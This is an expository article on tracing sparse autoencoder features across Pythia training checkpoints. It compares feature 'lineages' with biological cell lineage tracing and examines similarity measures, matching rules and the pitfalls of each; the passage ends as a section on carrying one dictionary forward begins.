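# Tracking learned features across training checkpoints, and whether they have lineages as cells do

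## Features, checkpoints and cell lineages

Feature tracking is a way to study how a neural network's representations develop during training. Researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at several points in training. They identify the features in each copy, meaning the properties of the input that the network has learned to respond to, and match them from one copy to the next. This lets them trace a feature present at the end of training back to when it first appeared, and perhaps to a broader feature from which it seems to have separated. These histories can be drawn as a family tree, much like those biologists have drawn for cells for more than a century. Whether biologists' terms, such as lineage, clone and fate, also suit features depends on how both kinds of tree arise.

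### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

The weights of a network are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each computed from a batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps. Many developers publish only the last checkpoint, which doesn't show how the network changed during training.

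Most tracking work on language models therefore uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million parameters. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covers roughly 300 billion. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

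Papers often number these checkpoints from 0 to 153, but the numbers are a poor guide to how far training has progressed. Checkpoint 10 is step 512, and checkpoint 21 is step 11,000, less than 8 percent of the way through. The remaining 132 checkpoints cover the rest of training. The network processes about 2.1 billion tokens between two late checkpoints, so a feature that forms and disappears within that gap won't appear in any saved checkpoint.

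When Pythia came out, other open model families had far fewer checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, taking the model with the fewest in each family. All Pythia models also saw their data in the same known order. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of the training texts that models can repeat word for word, used Pythia largely for this reason. Among the alternatives, the GPT-Neo models differ slightly in their data, and Cerebras-GPT came with no partly trained checkpoints. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024), which followed how the distribution of weights changes, used Pythia rather than BLOOM because Pythia allows comparison across model sizes as well as training steps.

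Because the data order and training code are public, researchers can also return to a checkpoint and continue training on different text, whereas biologists cannot return an embryo to an earlier stage. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of training with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, and the resulting models scored lower on a measure of gender bias.

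Few studies use every checkpoint, since each extra one takes more computing time. The memorization study evaluated seven checkpoints for most of its experiments. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how models come to tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, used all 154 for the 14-million-parameter model and 20 for the others. Pythia is also small and old, so findings about it describe weak models trained on English text.

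### From neurons to features

A model like Pythia passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for the token, called its activations. In Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, this vector has 1,024 entries. Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

Some neurons in a network can be understood by working out what each one responds to, but many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated, a condition called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 exactly perpendicular directions but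 for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each property its own.

The residual stream poses a further difficulty, because there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. No operation in the network treats individual coordinates specially, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers that read from it and write to it, and leave the computation essentially unchanged.

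Interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. According to Barez and colleagues, activity along that direction should predict whether the input has the property, and changing the activity should change the model's behavior accordingly. They also list representations that no single direction captures, so treating a feature as a direction is a working approximation.

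### Sparse autoencoders

To find such directions without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, on the activations of one checkpoint. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, and its decoder turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors of constants, all of them learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

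loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of z, multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes most entries to exactly zero, so each token's activations become a sum of a few directions. A latent is one entry of z together with its row of E and its column of D, and the dictionary is the full set of latents. A dictionary eight times as wide as the activations of Pythia-410M has 8,192 latents.

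Researchers usually fix the length of every column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could halve every entry of z and double every column of D, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making z any sparser. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z for each token.

A toy case with two-dimensional activations and three latents shows the arithmetic. Let the latents' decoder columns be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let c be zero, and let the encoder compute

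- latent 1: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- latent 2: ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)
- latent 3: ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 9.1)

Three tokens then give these values:

| Token | Activations | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

For token C the reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), with a squared error of 0.01. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.98, so the loss is 0.99. An SAE that used latents 1 and 2 for this token, at strengths 3 and 4, would reconstruct it perfectly and still do worse, since the penalty would be 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. (The value 4.9 is also slightly better than the exact 5, whose loss is 1.00. This tendency of the penalty to pull values below their true size is called shrinkage.)

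### Latents are not features

The activations of token C are the sum of those of A and B. Suppose the network represents only two properties, one along each axis, and token C has both. Then the network has two features, but the SAE has three latents. The SAE learns latent 3 because training penalizes one active latent less than two, and as a result latents 1 and 2 do not activate on token C, even though it has both of their properties. Barez and colleagues describe the same effect in real SAEs as feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. Real dictionaries also contain duplicates and latents that never activate, and according to the survey, many extracted "features" may play no causal part in the network's behavior.

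So a latent is part of the SAE used to measure the network, while a feature, if the assumptions hold, is a property of the network itself. Papers on the subject often use "feature" for both. This is a serious problem in a study of change over time, because a new latent at step 20,000 might mean that the network learned something between checkpoints, or only that this particular SAE divided up the same activations differently.

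A latent is commonly described by its firing pattern or its decoder direction, and the two descriptions can conflict. The firing pattern lists how strongly the latent is active on each token of a fixed sample of text. For latent 3 on tokens A, B and C, it is (0, 0, 4.9). The decoder direction is the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires, with one entry per dimension of activation space. For latent 3, it is (0.6, 0.8).

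The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents 2 and 3 have a fairly high cosine similarity of 0.8, yet they never fire on the same token. The opposite case, in which the firing pattern stays the same but the direction changes, matters more for tracking. If the network did exactly what it did before at the next checkpoint, but with its activation space rotated by a quarter turn, a new SAE would find latent 3 at (−0.8, 0.6), perpendicular to its old direction. Someone comparing only directions would conclude that one latent had disappeared and another had formed, even though the firing pattern was unchanged. A full quarter turn between neighboring checkpoints would be extreme, but smaller rotations are likely.

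### The correspondence problem

Suppose someone trains one SAE on Pythia-410M at step 10,000 and another at step 11,000, each with 8,192 latents. Which latent in the second SAE continues latent 512 in the first?

Latents in the two dictionaries can't be matched by index. An SAE starts from random weights, and swapping any two of its latents, along with their rows and columns in the weight matrices, leaves the loss unchanged. Latent 512 in one dictionary is therefore no more likely to match latent 512 in the other than any of the remaining 8,191. With 8,192 latents in each dictionary, there are about 67 million possible pairs.

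The activation space also changes between checkpoints, because the layers that produce it are still being trained. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that a single training step moves a token's activations by less than a small amount ε if gradients are bounded, the learning rate is small enough and the network depends smoothly on its weights. They acknowledge that real training may depart from these assumptions. Most Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart, so even where the bound holds, it guarantees only that activations move by less than 1,000ε from one to the next. Xu and colleagues also found that feature directions keep drifting after their meanings appear settled, and stabilize only late in training.

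A checkpoint identifies each weight and neuron by its position, so the weight at a given position in a given matrix at step 11,000 is the same parameter as at step 10,000. If features were neurons, they could be tracked the same way. But a feature is spread over many neurons, each of which takes part in many features, and the checkpoint doesn't record which combination of weights at one step continues which combination at another.

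Any claim that one latent continues another therefore depends on how a researcher chose to compare them. Usually the researcher computes the similarity of their firing patterns or decoder directions and calls the two latents a match if it exceeds a threshold. A chain of matches across successive checkpoints is a feature lineage. Researchers can avoid the numbering problem by starting each SAE from the previous one, or by training a crosscoder, a single SAE with one shared set of latents for several checkpoints. Latent 512 then keeps its number by construction. Neither the shared number nor the word "lineage" is evidence that the network has anything corresponding to this continuity.

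### How biologists trace cells

A similar problem arises with the cells of an adult animal. They all descend from one fertilized egg, but examining a muscle cell under a microscope does not reveal which embryonic cell it came from.

The most direct way to trace a cell lineage is to watch the cells divide. In *The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, Sulston, Schierenberg and colleagues (1983) followed the divisions in living eggs of a small transparent worm, sketching the nuclei by hand and using colors to show depth. They required at least two direct observations of each unique event. The embryo produces 671 cells, of which 113 undergo programmed death in the hermaphrodite, and the pattern is nearly the same in every individual. Together with earlier work on the larva, this completed the lineage of the whole animal, which the primer *A Transparent Window into Biology*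 describes as the first for any multicellular organism.

Biologists can't watch every cell division in a mouse, so they mark a cell and look for the mark in its descendants. Early marks such as injected dyes became fainter with each division. According to the review *The development of single-cell lineage tracing technology and its application in immunotherapy*, a good mark is heritable, stable, detectable later and harmless to the cell. DNA barcodes come close to meeting these criteria. *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives most space to a version in which a virus inserts a short random DNA sequence into the genome of each starting cell. The cell copies this barcode with the rest of its genome when it divides, so researchers can later sequence the descendants and group those that share a barcode.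 A barcode of N letters has 4ᴺ possible forms, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ for 28 letters, so two starting cells are very unlikely to get the same one. The cells also transcribe the barcode into RNA, so one measurement can recover both a cell's family and its current gene activity. Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, used barcodes of this kind to relate the early state of blood-forming cells to what their descendants became.

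Four terms from this work matter for the comparison with networks. Ancestry is the relation between a cell and the earlier cells from which it came by division. A clone is the set of all cells descended from one marked cell. Fate bias and clonal expansion are statements about clones, and a small invented example makes them concrete. Three marked blood progenitors, X, Y and Z, divide for some days, and a researcher then counts two types of white blood cell among their descendants:

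| Clone | Neutrophils | Monocytes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Z | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Fate bias is the tendency of a cell's descendants to become one type more often than the population average. Half of all the cells here are neutrophils, but 90 percent of clone X are, so X is biased toward neutrophils. Clone Z is biased away from neutrophils, and clone Y shows no bias. A small clone can look biased by chance. If each cell's type were an independent coin toss, a clone of three cells would be all neutrophils one time in eight. Swift, Horns and Quake (2023) note in *Lineage tracing reveals fate bias and transcriptional memory in human B cells* that even crude labeling techniques show that related cells in real clones tend toward similar fates.

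Clonal expansion is growth in the number of a cell's descendants relative to other clones. Each clone began as one of three cells. Z now makes up 60 percent of the population, so it has expanded. Y has grown from one cell to ten, but its share has fallen from a third to a tenth, so by this definition it has not expanded. The marks also help explain how a tumor grew back after treatment. Resistant cells already present may have multiplied, or surviving cells may have acquired new mutations. The review *Dynamic mutator states in cancer* recommends barcodes for telling these apart, provided the cells are marked before treatment.

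### Inherited marks and resemblance

Feature tracking resembles an easier method that biologists also use. They measure gene activity in thousands of cells at various stages, link the cells that look alike, and infer a path of development from the resulting graph. Wagner and Klein (2020), in *Lineage tracing meets single-cell omics*, insist that this path is a hypothesis. A fork in the graph shows only that the measured states diverge there, which need not correspond to a cell division or fate decision, whereas every fork in a true lineage tree is a division that took place.

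Wagner and Klein describe several ways in which resemblance can mislead. Cells with different origins can converge on the same state, after which their present state no longer reveals where they came from. Two populations whose fates are already fixed can look identical early on, so the graph shows a fork where no cell's fate was decided. The experiment may also have failed to measure whatever determines fate. More data of the same kind will not necessarily fix these problems, and Wagner and Klein regard lineage tracing as essential for recovering separate origins once states have converged. In the worm, grouping cells by appearance would misclassify the descent of some neurons. Most of the worm's neurons come from the outer layer of the embryo, but Sulston and colleagues found that some come from the middle layer and that a few are sisters of muscle cells.

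Researchers match latents by the similarity of their firing patterns or decoder directions, so convergence could be mistaken for descent. For example, a latent that fires on legal text could fade while the network builds a different representation of legal text from other weights. If the two fire on the same tokens, a chain of matches will link them as though one had become the other. Network researchers do have better records than biologists, however. Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, but researchers can run the same sentences through every checkpoint and, with Pythia, repeat a stretch of training with one thing changed.

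Training has no obvious equivalent of cell division. A clone exists because a cell makes a second copy of its genome, including any mark it carries, while training overwrites one set of weights in place. Yet latents do seem to split, and the share of text on which a latent fires can grow much as a clone's share of a cell population does. This leaves open which parts of the vocabulary of cell lineages have a counterpart in a network.

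## Matching dictionaries trained separately at each checkpoint

The most direct way to trace features across checkpoints is to train an SAE on each checkpoint separately, then match latents between the dictionaries. Nothing links the dictionaries during training, so a close match between two latents is at least some evidence about the network. But the matches also depend on the similarity measure, matching rule and threshold, so different choices can produce different histories from the same two dictionaries.

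Inglis made an early attempt in *Sparse Features Through Time*, a four-week project from a 2024 course on AI alignment. Inglis trained SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia-70M and tested whether their latents had recognizable partners across checkpoints. Inglis found that they did, and that simpler features appeared earlier in training than more complex ones. This fits the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis, that networks learn simple statistics of their data, such as word frequencies, before more intricate ones. Matching may exaggerate the effect, though. A latent that fires on one particular word is easy to match because the text alone determines where it fires. A complex feature may exist earlier in a rougher form that fires on somewhat different tokens, and if the matching rule misses this form, the feature will seem to appear later than it did.

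### From checkpoints to a list of matches

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and train one SAE on its activations at each checkpoint, with the same dictionary size, sparsity setting and training text.
2. Run a fixed sample of other text through every checkpoint and its SAE, and record how strongly each latent fires on each token.
3. Drop the latents that almost never fire, and compute the similarity between every remaining latent at one checkpoint and every remaining latent at the next.
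4. Use this table to assign partners.
5. Keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A later latent without a partner counts as a birth, and an earlier one without a partner as a disappearance.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied these steps to Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, using one-to-one assignment and a threshold of 0.5. They dropped every latent that fired on fewer than 100 of the 20,000 tokens in their sample (0.5 percent). Each of their SAEs for Pythia-160M has 49,152 latents, but only about 900 pass this filter at layer 2 at each of the last two checkpoints, which shrinks the similarity table from 2.4 billion entries to about 830,000. A feature that responds to one person's name will almost certainly fall below the cutoff, so a record built this way covers only features that are fairly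 common in the text.

### Three measures of similarity

Let latent j fire with strength hⱼ(x) on token x, and let dⱼ be its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Latent j then adds hⱼ(x)dⱼ to the reconstruction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to measure how similar latent j is to a latent k in another SAE. E stands for the average over tokens.

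- Decoder similarity: s_dec = dⱼ · dₖ
- Activation similarity: s_act = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])
- Causal similarity: s_caus = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

In the last formula, eⱼ(x) is the change in the output from ablating (removing) the latent's contribution. It equals F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x)), where a(x) is the activation vector and F is the rest of the network, from this layer to the output.

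Stecher and colleagues use a version of activation similarity that first subtracts each latent's mean, which makes it an ordinary correlation. This changes little for latents that rarely fire. But if two latents fire independently, each at a constant strength on 80 percent of tokens, their correlation is 0 while s_act is 0.8. The calculation should include tokens on which only one of the two latents fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares latents across different language models, keeps these tokens because the latents really do differ on them.

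Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have decoder similarity 1 and activation similarity 0, or the reverse, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation vector exactly. Suppose all activation vectors lie along one direction g, so that a = zg for some positive number z that varies from token to token. One latent fires with strength z when z is at most 2, and another fires with strength z when z is above 2. Both have decoder direction g, so together they reconstruct every vector. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity is 0. For the reverse, let a = z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ perpendicular. Two latents both fire with strength z on every token, one adding g₁ and the other g₂, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

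These examples are deliberately artificial, so they don't show how often the measures disagree in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 and found that the two measures agreed closely, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87 among pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5. That is a good reason to use decoder similarity within one network, since it can be computed from the SAEs' weights without any text.

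Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well and still contain different latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof for a simplified linear autoencoder whose decoder W has perpendicular columns of length 1. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is any rotation, leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged, because it depends only on WWᵀ, and WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. Each new latent, however, is a mixture of the old ones. The sparsity penalty in a real SAE limits this mixing, but reconstruction error alone can't rule it out.

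Causal similarity is closest to what most people would mean by two latents "doing the same thing". Suvorikova and colleagues relate it to the other measures by treating F as linear, with a constant matrix of slopes J. Then

s_caus = s_act × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the absolute value of the causal similarity can't exceed the activation similarity. Decoder similarity gives no such bound, because the later layers can cancel some directions and stretch others. Perpendicular decoder directions can therefore have identical effects, and nearly parallel ones can have opposite effects. Real networks are not linear, so J can vary from token to token. The bound then requires an activation similarity that weights each token by how strongly the output responds there, and it holds only approximately when the ablations are large.

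The calculation also works for two checkpoints with different slopes J₁ and J₂, since the second factor is still a cosine, between J₁dⱼ and J₂dₖ. The output scores refer to the same vocabulary at every checkpoint, so they are directly comparable. The drawback is the compute required, because every latent needs its own run through the rest of the network.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this kind of test on networks that process images. Li took SAEs trained on the same layer, matched their latents one to one by decoder similarity, then ablated each latent and, separately, its match. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled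 the matches.

Li also gives a cheaper test that compares what the two latents add at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. If the strengths are equal, an error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.875. A pair with c = ρ = 0.7, which many matching rules would accept, has an error of 1.02, slightly worse than the error of exactly 1 from ablating nothing in place of the first latent. On the first set of test images, this formula mispredicted the outcome of the full output test for at most 1.3 percent of pairs. So a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 picks out latents that resemble each other, but many will not be interchangeable.

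### Comparing directions across checkpoints

When two SAEs read from the same checkpoint, a given direction has the same meaning in both. Suvorikova and colleagues assume this, since they compare SAEs at one location in a fixed network. The assumption may not hold across checkpoints, because the residual stream can rotate during training without changing what the network computes, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also points out. Decoder similarity can then fall even for a feature whose firing pattern and effect on the output have not changed.

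McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured how much of this happens in a Pythia-70M model by moving an SAE from step 3,000 to step 143,000. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and negative when the SAE does worse than always predicting the mean. It was 0.907 on the SAE's own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. McCann then fitted a single rotation that brought the two checkpoints' activations on the same text as close together as possible. With this correction, explained variance rose to 0.73. Rotation therefore accounts for most of the failure but not all of it. (A rotation can't correct a change in the length of the activation vectors, for example.)

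McCann's figures also give a rough estimate of how this affects decoder similarity. The distance between the fitted rotation R and the identity I, which leaves every vector unchanged, was ‖R − I‖ = 16.81. For a rotation in n dimensions, ‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. With n = 512, the trace is about 371, so a randomly chosen direction has an average cosine of 371/512, or about 0.72, with its rotated copy. A feature changed only by this rotation would typically pass a threshold of 0.5 but could easily fail one of 0.7. The estimate is rough because real features are not random directions. These two checkpoints also span nearly all of training, so decoder similarity should usually be higher between neighboring checkpoints.

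Stecher and colleagues found a larger gap between the two kinds of similarity. They examined about 50 long-lived lineages in each model and compared each latent at step 1,000 with its counterpart at the end of training. The firing patterns already correlated strongly, while the decoder directions were close to random relative to their final values. The firing correlation is partly a product of how they chose the lineages, which they selected for stable firing patterns, but this selection does not explain the change in directions. That change agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues observed, and with *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), which also describes features that rotate during training.

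High decoder similarity can mislead too. McCann compared Pythia-70M models trained from different random starts, and at least 99 percent of latents in the middle layers had a partner with a decoder similarity above 0.5. The average similarity was above 0.9. Yet an SAE trained on one model and applied to another gave negative explained variance in most layers, and the rotation between the models looked completely random, which should make corresponding directions nearly perpendicular. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated space, but this doesn't explain why the decoders agree. The SAEs may all have started from the same random decoder and stayed close to it. If so, starting the SAE from the same point at every checkpoint could produce matches that have little to do with the network.

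Comparing directions is safer when the weights have changed only a little. *SAEPO* (2026) kept one SAE fixed while training a small Qwen model further by reinforcement learning, and the SAE still reconstructed activations well. For more distant checkpoints, one can fit a rotation before comparing directions, or compare firing patterns, which don't depend on the coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024) matched latents across separate models, which have no common activation space, by correlating their activations.

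Firing patterns depend on the sample of text. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the same trained SAEs of a very small story-writing model disagreed slightly more on stories about family than on stories about animals. A tracking study that used different text at different checkpoints would mix this effect with changes in the network.

### Choosing partners

Suppose an old dictionary contains latents A and B, a new one contains X, Y and Z, and their similarities are as follows:

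| | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

The simplest rule links each latent to its best match in the other dictionary, and several latents may share a match. The result depends on which dictionary one starts from. For example, if the old dictionary has latents A and B and the new one has X and Y, matching from old to new might link A to X and B to Y, while matching from new to old links both X and Y to A.

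One-to-one assignment uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairs with the greatest total similarity. Researchers usually compute it with the Hungarian algorithm. Here the best total is 1.36, from pairing A with X and B with Y. The next best is 0.92, from pairing A with X and B with Z.

With a threshold of 0.5, the rules give these histories:

| Rule | Links kept | Resulting history |
| --- | --- | --- |
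| Best new partner for each old latent | A–X, B–Y | A and B continue; Z is born |
| Best old partner for each new latent | A–X, A–Y | A splits into X and Y; B disappears; Z is born |
| Only pairs that are each other's best partner | A–X | A continues; B disappears; Y and Z are born |
| One-to-one assignment | A–X, B–Y | A and B continue; Z is born |
| Every pair above the threshold | A–X, A–Y, B–Y | A may have split; A and B may have merged into Y; Z is born |

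Y resembles A slightly more than it resembles B, but one-to-one assignment matches Y to B because A is already matched to X. A may have split into X and Y, but the assignment can't show this. Instead, it treats Y as a continuation of B, which is doubtful because their similarity is only just above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.53 removes that match, so B counts as having disappeared and Y as new. The possible split remains hidden because A still can't have a second match.

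A stricter rule requires each latent to be the other's best partner. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAEs before and after deleting some of a network's weights, uses this rule as its main measure because it is stricter, and reports results at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The most generous rule matches each latent to its best partner without any restriction. *SharedSAE* points out that this gives an upper bound on what any one-to-one assignment could achieve.

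For SAEs trained on one unchanged layer, the choice of rule seems to matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that best-partner and one-to-one matching gave nearly identical sets of matched latents. Of the latents matched under either rule, 97.8 percent were matched under both. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found similar average similarities under both rules in Pythia-160M. The latents with higher similarity under best-partner matching were those whose best partner had been assigned to another latent under one-to-one matching, as happens to Y in the example.

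The choice of matching rule can still matter for tracking. If features split between checkpoints, the splits will mostly be among the few latents on which the rules disagree. Either rule is adequate for measuring only the share of latents that persist, but a study that counts splits shouldn't start from a one-to-one list of matches.

### Sharing a latent among several partners

Suvorikova and colleagues propose a rule that allows partial matches, based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. The material here is activation energy. A latent's energy is E[hⱼ²], its average squared strength, and its share is that energy divided by the dictionary's total. A transport plan specifies how much of each old latent's share goes to each new latent, and it must use up every old share and fill every new one exactly. The cost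 of moving one unit from j to k is 2(1 − s_act), which is zero for a perfect match.

Suppose the similarities in the example are activation similarities. Let A and B have 80 and 20 percent of the energy in the old dictionary, and let X, Y and Z have 50, 40 and 10 percent in the new one. The cheapest plan is

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
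| Total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

Most of A's energy goes to X, but three-eighths goes to Y and supplies three-quarters of Y's energy. One-to-one assignment discarded this link between A and Y. Half of B's energy goes to Z, although the two have almost no similarity, because the plan must assign all of B's energy. A transported share therefore doesn't by itself show that two features match. Suvorikova and colleagues also compute the share that goes to sufficiently similar partners. With a similarity cutoff of 0.5, that share is 100 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

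In practice they add a small penalty that spreads each latent's energy a little more widely and makes the plan unique and quick to compute. They describe two real latents that both respond to words such as "mom" and "dad". The plan sends 98.75 percent of the first latent's energy to the second, where it makes up only 54.76 percent of the total. The second latent has about 1.8 times the energy of the first, so nearly half of its energy must come from other latents. A one-to-one list would record this pair as a single match. Such shares can also represent splits and absorption, at least in idealized cases.

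The matching rule also affects comparisons of whole dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether SAEs disagree more on the family stories than on the animal stories. The difference was 15.0 times its standard error with energy-weighted transport, 6.9 times with best partners, 1.5 times with equal-weight transport and 1.1 times with one-to-one assignment. They caution that the methods measure different quantities, so the method with the largest number is not necessarily the best.

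Suvorikova and colleagues tested transport on SAEs of unchanged networks, and two of its properties can mislead when it is used to compare checkpoints. The latents' shares of energy always add up to 100 percent, so when one latent grows stronger, the shares of all the others fall even if they haven't changed. The transport plan also has no way to represent a latent as new. A wholly new latent still receives energy from old ones, and only the high transport cost shows that it has no real predecessor.

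### Thresholds and long chains

Two latents can have an activation similarity of 0.5 and still differ greatly. If one fires on 400 tokens and the other fires on 100 of those tokens, all at the same strength, their similarity is 100/√(400 × 100), or 0.5. A link between them could mean that the feature has narrowed to a quarter of its former range, or that it has broken up and the second latent is one piece of it.

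Small differences can also accumulate along a lineage. Suppose a latent at one checkpoint fires on French text, its match at the next fires equally on French text and computer code, and the match after that fires only on code. Each consecutive pair has a similarity of about 0.71, which passes even a threshold of 0.7, but the first and last latents never fire together. A simple safeguard is to compare the two ends of a lineage directly, as Stecher and colleagues did for their long-lived lineages.

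### How the SAE's training data affects matching

Some latents fail to match because the SAEs have seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The language model stayed fixed. They matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, one to one. A latent had a consistent counterpart if both matchings selected the same partner, and it counted as a strict match if both cosines also exceeded 0.7. For the model Gemma-2-2B and two types of SAE, they found:

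| SAE type | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has trained long enough for tracking. Weaker matches could also pair latents that respond to different things. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average above 0.8, both latents responded to the same comparative words. Each pair is a single example chosen to illustrate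 its range.

In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has thousands of latents, so this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with separate random starts would probably agree less than those in the table.

More data removes the disagreement only if other conditions also hold. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs converge on the same latents if, among other things, they optimize the same objective on the same distribution of activations and that objective has a single best dictionary. SAEs trained on different checkpoints don't meet the first condition, because the activations differ. The second often fails too, since SAEs trained on the same checkpoint from different random initializations also learn partly different latents.

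SAEs trained on different collections of text also tend to share fewer latents. The rule for selecting activation vectors within one collection can matter too. Ghosh and colleagues tried choosing vectors that lay far from those already chosen, which favored unusually long ones. Such a rule would be risky when comparing checkpoints, because typical vector lengths change during training. At layer 2 of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues measured an average length of 30.8 at step 10,000 and 13.6 at the end of training. Using the same random sample of tokens for every checkpoint avoids the problem.

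By these standards, the SAEs in the Pythia study had little training. Stecher and colleagues trained each one for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or at most 256,000 activation vectors, about a twentieth of the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tried. The percentages do not apply directly here, since Stecher and colleagues matched firing patterns and used a lower threshold. They also report replicating their long-lived lineages with SAEs trained on more data. Latents with no match at any other checkpoint are much more open to doubt, because an undertrained SAE can produce them at a checkpoint where the network learned nothing new.

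## Carrying one dictionary forward through training

Training a new SAE from scratch at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, and the links then found between latents depend on the matching rule. Xu and colleagues avoid both problems with SAE-Track, a method they first posted in December 2024 and revised in 2025. They train an SAE on the first checkpoint in the usual way, then start each later checkpoint's SAE from the trained weights of the previous one. Each latent keeps its index across checkpoints, so no matching is needed.

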